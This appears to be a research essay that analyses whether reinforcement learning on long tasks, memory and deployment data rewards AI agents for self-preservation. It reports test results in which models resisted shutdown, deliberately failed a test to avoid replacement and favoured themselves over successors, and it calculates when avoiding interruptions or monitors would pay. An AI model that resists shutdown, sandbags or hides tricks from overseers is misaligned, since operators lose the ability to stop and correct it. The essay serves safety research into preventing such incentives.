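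One of Zhang and colleagues' results is hard to explain as role-play. When they rewrote the consequences in their scenarios as an exaggerated disaster, agents blocked the desired outcome about 6 percentage points less often. If agents were mainly following a dramatic script, more drama should have made them block it more often. The exaggeration may have made the scenario less believable, but disbelief doesn't reliably stop the behaviour either. At least 95% of the recorded reasoning from Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B included a statement that the model was probably in a test, yet the models still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of those episodes, respectively. A dramatic script also doesn't explain why a model would try to finish a software repair before stopping.

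An older result seems to give more direct evidence about training because it compares different amounts of it, which tests of finished models usually can't do. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about their preferences. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) reports that the models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. But the feedback may have rewarded only talk of wanting to continue, as in the earlier example of the chatbot that pleads to stay.

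Newer models respond differently to the same questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny any wish to survive when it answered immediately. When it reasoned at length, it expressed more of a wish to survive, though it often wondered whether the preference was real or simulated. How long a model reasons before answering can therefore matter as much as how it was trained, although other models didn't show the same pattern.

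### A learned value on continuing

Some evidence does fit a model that values its own continuation. Agents resisted deletion more than restriction, and they deliberately failed a test that would have led to their replacement. Schlatter and colleagues found that telling models they would never run again modestly raised their resistance to shutdown, but only in models that already resisted. Matteo Migliarini and colleagues tested for this preference without giving models conflicting instructions. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), they asked models to judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the system due for replacement and once as the proposed replacement, and checked whether the two verdicts conflicted. Models favoured themselves most when the successor was only slightly better.

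That last detail suggests a weak preference, one that decides close cases but not those where the successor is clearly superior. A strong preference would be hard to reconcile with the three models that accepted shutdown in every episode after submitting their answers, or that complied even though they expected to be wiped. It would also be hard to reconcile with agents that protected a tool as readily as themselves.

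Even a weak preference for self-continuity may not have come from reinforcement learning. A character learned from human writing would also mind deletion more than restriction, and would favour itself over a successor in a close contest. The test results don't distinguish between these sources because both predict the same choices. But a preference learned from text should already be present after pretraining, while one created by rewards should grow as training on tasks continues.

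The ranking of released models gives a rough check on whether self-preservation grows with more reinforcement learning. In Palisade's test, the most capable models resisted shutdown most, as we would expect if it did. In the newer benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon had the three lowest rates, below even GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. If heavy training on tasks steadily taught models to preserve themselves, the order should be closer to the reverse.

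This comparison has two confounders. Weak models sometimes end the conversation before carrying out a step, which can look like self-preservation. The newest models have also had the most recent safety training, which makes it hard to tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol learned little self-preservation from its coding tasks or learned some that later training suppressed.

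## How longer tasks and persistent memory change the payoff

In ordinary coding tasks, an agent rarely raises its score by protecting its run. But developers now train agents on longer tasks and teach them to keep notes, and may also train them on the work they do for users. Any of these changes could lead training to reinforce behavior that preserves the agent's continuity, if the agent can affect whether it continues, its return depends on whether it does, and the training update reflects that difference in return.

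### Longer runs

In the hypothetical coding task, an uninterrupted attempt earned an average reward of 0.6, and interruptions spoiled 1% of episodes. A protective action that prevented half of the interruptions but carried a reward penalty of 0.01 lowered the average reward by a net 0.007.

Now suppose that 1% is the risk of an interruption in each hour of running. The chance of getting through n hours without one is 0.99ⁿ, so interruptions end 1% of one-hour runs and about 24% of 27-hour runs. In the longer run, the same action raises the chance of continuing by 0.12, and its payoff is

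0.12 × 0.6 − 0.01 ≈ +0.06

The payoff turns positive when runs last longer than about three and a half hours.

The benefit could also be easier to detect during training. In the one-hour task, random variation could hide it even across 50,000 attempts of each kind. In the 27-hour task, a few hundred attempts of each kind would usually reveal it, though running them would take thousands of hours.

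A long task produces this payoff only if interruptions occur during training, the agent can avoid them, an interrupted run loses reward, and training doesn't punish the avoidance. If the training program discards interrupted runs, the action's only effect on reward is to lower it by 0.01, however long the task is. If the program scores the work done so far, and interruptions come halfway through on average, the payoff falls to about +0.03.

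Punishment can remove the remaining gain. If a monitor caught 12% of the attempts in which the agent uses the protective action, and the program scored those attempts 0, the gain in the 27-hour task would disappear. However, training would still favour any way of avoiding interruptions that the monitor misses.

The payoff also depends on how much effort the precaution takes. Disabling a timer takes one step, while watching for threats may take effort every hour. If the precaution reduced reward by 0.01 per hour, the total reduction over the whole run would be 0.27, and the payoff would be about −0.20.

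### Human time and running time

The 27-hour figure comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

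The 27-hour figure is uncertain. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 27-hour horizon, the range would be about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the reanalysis.

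METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. If a task takes a person 27 hours, an agent working five times as fast would finish it in 5.4 hours. With a 1% risk of interruption per hour, its total risk is about 5%, and the payoff of the protective action falls from +0.06 to +0.006. If the agent works more than eight times as fast as a person, the payoff is negative.

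A time horizon also describes a finished model, which may succeed at tasks longer than any it trained on. Wang and colleagues used rollouts of almost two hours for building whole software projects, which is long for a published training report. At that length, the protective action would have a payoff of −0.004.

But this could change soon. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times as long in a year. An agent working at five times human speed would then need 54 hours for a task at its horizon, and would have a 42% chance of being interrupted. If companies trained agents on such tasks and the other conditions held, the payoff would be about +0.12.

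Some of this work won't need long runs. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. That knowledge has to last until the work is done, though the process that gathered it may not need to keep running.

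### Summaries within one task

A long task can produce more text than a model can process at once. The agent can continue if a summary replaces the early part of its history, a step called compaction. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write these summaries as part of the task. The developers of GLM-5.2, a large open model, also used the method.

In this training, the model works on a software problem until fewer than 10,240 tokens of its context remain. The program then prompts it to summarise the goal, what it has done, any unresolved errors and what to try next. The model continues in a new context that contains the summary and usually the last two turns. This process, called compaction, can happen up to three times in a rollout.

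At the end, the program gives one reward for the whole rollout, based on whether the solution is correct. The update applies that reward to everything the model wrote, including its summaries. Li and colleagues chose not to reward good summaries separately because designers may not know which details will matter.

Each segment of the rollout goes through the update separately, so the program could easily treat the final reward as if it had arrived at the end of every segment. Early actions would then get too much credit. To correct this, Li and colleagues multiply the advantages in each segment by

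(γλ)ᴺ

where N is the number of tokens the model writes after that segment, and λ is a number below 1 that makes credit fade with distance.

They tested the effect on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With compaction but without this training, the model GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.8% of the tasks. It solved 64.5% after training that left the summaries out of the update, and 66.4% after training that included them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the three figures were 21.3%, 21.7% and 26.2%. The summaries grew longer and more detailed when the update included them, and shorter when it didn't.

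Here all three conditions hold for the agent's memory. The agent decides what to write, its score depends on what it writes, and the training update depends on differences in that score. Training therefore rewards an agent for preserving information.

Similar systems pass credit back in different ways. In *MEMENTO* (2026), notes from earlier context windows also receive credit from the final outcome, but the reward depends partly on whether the notes are valid and the model's stated confidence is accurate. *ReSum* (2025) shares one reward among all the segments of a rollout, but Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't train the model that writes the summaries.

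A final score is an imprecise measure of a note's value. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), a report on training models to maintain long-term memory, explains why. A note from an early session may matter only when a much later question asks about it. If one good note and one bad action lead to a wrong answer, the final score penalises both. All the attempts in a small group may also get the same score, which leaves no advantage to learn from. Hy-Memory therefore rewards more direct results, such as whether a stored fact can still be recovered. *FoldAct* (2025) adds a separate reward for summaries that keep critical information. It describes a cycle in which poor summaries lower the reward and make the next version of the model worse, so that it writes even poorer summaries.

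Assigning credit to an action that protects memory would also be difficult. Backing up a file in the first hour might prevent a failure in the twentieth, but a single score at the end of the task is weak evidence that the backup helped.

### What a copy with the same notes would earn

Compaction removes most of the old context however well the task is going, so the agent can't gain anything by trying to preserve that context. Anything the agent needs later has to be in the new context or in files in the sandbox.

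Suppose that, just after a compaction, the program stops the process and starts a copy of the model on another machine, with the same weights, the same context and an exact copy of the sandbox. The copy receives the same input as the original would have, so it chooses each action with the same probabilities and has the same expected return. If the copy's score counts for the original, V and D are equal and protecting the process has a payoff of −c.

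The notes can also come from a different model. Li and colleagues gave one agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, summaries written by different models. It solved 50.5% of the tasks with its own summaries, 49.0% with those of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 55.5% with those of Qwen3.5-27B. The gap between its own summaries and the best ones is ten tasks in 200, so chance may explain part of it. Still, the agent had no great advantage from writing the summaries itself.

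Other systems deliberately use one model to write summaries and another to read them. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a single summariser that worked with five different models, including GPT-6, and cut the cost of tasks by 70% while performance fell by 0.04. The summariser learned by reconstructing hidden parts of recorded rollouts, without running any of the tasks. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), the summariser's reward comes from a solver whose weights stay fixed while the summariser learns.

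An agent could gain by protecting its notes, because a copy that started without them would do worse. If the notes are in a file that a careless clean-up command would delete, attempts that avoid the command would tend to score higher, and training would favour avoiding it. In compaction training, though, the program holds the summary and no action can delete it, so the model is rewarded only for what it writes.

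The results also show that continuing past one context window helps only if the agent can use the extra running time. Without compaction, a run ends when the context is full. After ordinary reinforcement learning, GLM-4.5-Air scored 58.3% on SWE-bench Verified when runs ended there and 62.5% when compaction let them continue. But the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 52.5% to 48.2% when its runs could continue, perhaps because it had never learned to work from a summary.

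Training with compaction didn't lead the larger model to prolong its runs either. It used fewer compactions and tool calls than before training, apparently because better summaries kept it from repeating work.

### Memory that lasts beyond an episode

Persistent memory is information that a later run can read. An agent can have it without getting any reward for providing it, because storing information does not automatically credit the run that produced it.

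*Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) describes an agent with a bank of complete records from earlier tasks. For each new task, a separate model called the curator turns the relevant records into notes for the agent. Training rewards the curator based on the result of that same task, so credit is easy to assign. Earlier runs receive no reward when their records help with later tasks. The program stores those records regardless, so the agent has no way to preserve its own memory during a run and no reason to do so.

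*MemQ* (2026) passes credit back between tasks by learning a value for each stored memory. When a memory helps with a task, some of the credit goes to the older memories that helped to create it. The share depends on how many links separate the two memories, not on how much time has passed. If each link halved the credit, a memory that helped directly would get 1, the one it was built from 0.5, and the one before that 0.25. MemQ uses these values to choose which memories to retrieve, so useful ones keep being used even after the runs that wrote them have ended.

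Training can also add up reward over several episodes, which gives an agent a reason to prepare for later ones. Duan and colleagues introduced an early example, RL², in 2016. As Jiang and colleagues explain, such methods use a recurrent network, whose internal memory carries information through several episodes of the same task, and training maximises the total reward from all of them. Over many tasks, the network learns to explore in the first episode and use what it found in the next. It can do this without changing its weights between episodes.

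Jiang and colleagues do the same with written reflections. With their discount factor of 0.6 between attempts, the coding agent's notes, which cost it 0.01 and raise the next run's score by 0.3, would have a payoff of

0.6 × 0.3 − 0.01 = +0.17

Suppose the agent could also back up its notes for a further penalty of 0.01. The backup would increase expected reward only if the notes had more than about a 6% chance of being lost without it.

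This kind of training can reward continuity of memory, but each run still ends on schedule. Training would reward prolonging the series of attempts only if failed attempts earned something. Suppose a near miss earned 0.3, a success earned 1 and ended the series, and an agent could make ten attempts with no discounting. Ten near misses would earn 3, so the agent would earn more by never succeeding than by succeeding on the first attempt. The scoring rules of Jiang and colleagues and of *MAGE* would both prevent this.

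Credit is harder to assign fairly over a long series of sessions. Two attempts that began alike may have very different memories by the fifth session, so a higher score in that session may come from better notes taken in the first. *Memory-R2* (2026) therefore combines credit over the whole series with a comparison of several runs of one session, all starting from the same stored memory. The comparison shows which choices in that session were good, while the credit over the whole series still rewards notes that help much later.

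### Learning without resets

In most training, resets limit how much an agent can reduce its own future reward. Some robots learn without resets because putting everything back by hand after each attempt is slow. If such a robot knocks a block off the table, it may earn no reward until somebody picks the block up. Training can then favour keeping the block within reach and, for the same reason, keeping the robot upright and charged.

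A task that has no natural end is called a continuing task. Designers can score it by the average reward per step, which I write here as r̄. The return for an action is then how far the later rewards rise above or fall below that average:

G = (r₁ − r̄) + (r₂ − r̄) + (r₃ − r̄) + …

Suppose a warehouse robot earns an average reward of 0.7 per minute, and a worker is about to switch it off for 30 minutes. The robot can dodge the worker, but it would lose 5 in reward from missed work. Even if the robot's task and the worker's reason for stopping it stay the same, whether dodging increases the robot's total reward depends on how the program counts the time off. If the program records a reward of 0 for every minute the robot is off, the robot loses 30 × 0.7 = 21 by being switched off, so dodging gives it a net gain of 16. If the program pauses the clock while the robot is off, the robot loses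 nothing by being switched off, so dodging gives it a net loss of 5.

Among ordinary training methods, this comes closest to the endless future that Turner and colleagues assumed in their theorem about shutdown. If time spent off still counts, the average reward of a robot that stays off forever falls toward zero. But a single robot can't learn this from its own experience, because it stops learning when it shuts off for good. It can experience only temporary stops, so it would have to generalise from those or share data with other robots.

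Without a reset, an action can also get credit for rewards that come much later, though discounting may still limit this. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a reward's weight halves with every 69 minutes of delay, so an event next week has practically no effect on today's update.

### Training on deployed agents

A company could also keep training a model on records of the model's work for users. Deployment involves real interruptions, such as people closing conversations, cancelling jobs and switching off servers. An agent with real tools may have more ways to avoid these interruptions than it would in a sandbox.

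Whether a chatbot gets more reward by avoiding the end of a conversation depends on how the company scores the records. Suppose the company wants to keep users engaged, so it gives the chatbot a reward of 0.01 for every message a user sends. If the chatbot learns to raise a new topic whenever someone says goodbye, and this brings four more messages on average, the habit adds 0.04 to its reward. Training then rewards prolonging the current run. If the company scores only whether the chatbot solved the user's problem, the extra messages add no reward.

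The company also needs a rule for scoring cancelled jobs. If it counts each one as a failure, a coding agent can raise its score by working in a way that users don't want to interrupt, as the driving agent did with its passengers, or by making itself harder to stop. Leaving cancelled jobs out of training weakens both incentives.

Deployment can favour continuity in another way, because an agent that keeps running produces more records. Suppose each copy of a model has done five jobs when it receives a message to stop. Half of the copies stop, and the other half ignore the message and do five more. All of them succeed at 60% of their jobs. The company then trains the next version to imitate the successful jobs. Each copy that stopped contributes three examples and each copy that carried on contributes six, so two-thirds of the examples come from copies that ignored the message. If the same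 habit shows in their ordinary work, such as by skipping messages while busy, the next version will learn more of it.

This effect depends on the type of update. Measured against the average of 0.6, each success has an advantage of +0.4 and each failure −0.6. Ten jobs then contribute 6 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, the same as five jobs, so a copy gains nothing by producing more records of average quality. It does gain if training only imitates successes, because failures then subtract nothing.

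The effect resembles natural selection more closely than anything in episodic training does, because a system that survives longer leaves more behind. But only a habit spreads, and the new version's weights still replace the old ones.

### Planning ahead and caring about the distant future

Training on longer episodes could also change what an agent cares about. Carlsmith considers a model trained on month-long episodes and penalised for ignoring consequences several weeks away. Such a model has to plan much further ahead than one trained on five-minute episodes. If it seeks reward, it may have a reason to help seize control of the scoring process, as long as this would increase its reward within the month.

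Even when an episode lasts a month, no update can depend on the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion, so training gives the model no direct reason to care about them. If the model gave up reward within the month to benefit the distant future, training would penalise it. Carlsmith points out that this argument applies equally to five-minute and year-long episodes.

Training on month-long episodes could reward an agent for keeping its run going until the month is over, but not for protecting the run, the memory or the weights after that. This limit does little to help an operator who wants to stop the agent on the third day, because nearly all of the reward may still be to come.

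Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that longer episodes make it somewhat more likely that a model will develop goals that extend beyond them. The model would be more used to thinking about long-term consequences and better at predicting them, which could serve a longer-term goal if one arose. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to conclude "whatever, I'll just optimize over the indefinite future". He can't find a good justification for it. The argument that caring about all time is a simpler goal than caring about a fixed period would apply to a model trained on short episodes too, since "five minutes" isn't clearly simpler than "a month".

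Very long episodes are also impractical. A company that wants a model to raise its profits over a year can't wait a year for each score. Carlsmith expects that developers might instead build agents out of several trained parts, or reward short-term actions that seem likely to lead to the long-term result. He worries about the second approach because people's judgments are noisy. An evaluator may be able to tell that a plan will probably make money, but not whether it will also do harm, so training could instil a long-term goal that nobody intended.

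Such an evaluator could also reward continuity by accident. A plan for a year-long project looks more likely to succeed if it includes backups and protection against interruptions. If the evaluator scores such plans higher, the model learns to include these precautions, even though no update has depended on whether the model kept running.

### Comparing the payoffs

The table uses the numbers from the examples above, so each payoff is on the scale of its own example. As before, c is the cost of the protective action.

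| Set-up | What could continue | Payoff of preserving it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour run with a 1% risk per hour | Current run | −0.007 | Interruptions are rare |
| 27-hour run with the same risk | Current run | +0.06 | Interruptions are common and lose all the reward |
| 27-hour human task at five times human speed | Current run | +0.006 | The agent runs for only 5.4 hours |
| Summaries within a task, with credit for a copy's work | Current run | −c | A copy with the same notes and files earns as much |
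| Notes for the next run, each run scored separately | Memory | −0.01 | The update ignores the next run |
| Notes for the next run, reward added up over both | Memory | +0.17 | The next run's score counts |
| Continuing task, clock runs while the robot is off | Current run | +16 | Every minute off lowers the average |
| Continuing task, clock pauses while the robot is off | Current run | −5 | Minutes off don't count |
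| Chatbot rewarded for each message from the user | Current run | +0.04 | Longer conversations earn more |

None of these set-ups rewards an agent for keeping its old weights. That would require an outer loop that selects among whole models, or a return that counts reward the same weights earn later.

### Keeping the payoff at zero

Designers can break any of the three conditions. The simplest step is to ensure that none of the agent's actions can affect the controls for stopping a run. This becomes harder as agents get access to more tools, and it doesn't stop an agent from persuading a person to let it continue.

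They can also make sure that an interruption doesn't count against the agent by leaving interrupted runs out of the update, pausing the clock, or bootstrapping at the cut-off, depending on the task. Leaving runs out is wasteful for long tasks, and would discard 24% of attempts in the 27-hour example. Using DReST to make agents neutral about how long they run would also be wasteful there.

For long tasks, it may be better to credit an agent for work that a successor finishes. When an interruption ends a run, the program starts another copy with the same files and notes, and the first agent receives the final score. Suppose the handover lowers the average reward from 0.6 to 0.57. In the 27-hour task, the protective action then has a payoff of 0.12 × 0.03 − 0.01, or about −0.006. Training would discourage the action, even though 24% of the agent's runs still end early.

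This works only if the notes are good. If the successor averages just 0.4 because it has to repeat much of the work, the payoff of avoiding the interruption rises to about +0.01. But writing notes good enough to raise that average to 0.57 would add more, about 0.04, to the agent's expected return, since the agent needs a successor in 24% of its runs. The training that Li and colleagues developed teaches agents to write better notes.

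Crediting an agent for its successor's work extends the incentivized episode to cover another run. An agent that has found a way to cheat the tests could then get more reward by explaining the trick in its notes, or by telling its successor to hide it. Designers would therefore have to check what agents write to each other, and score the finished work in a way that neither agent can influence.
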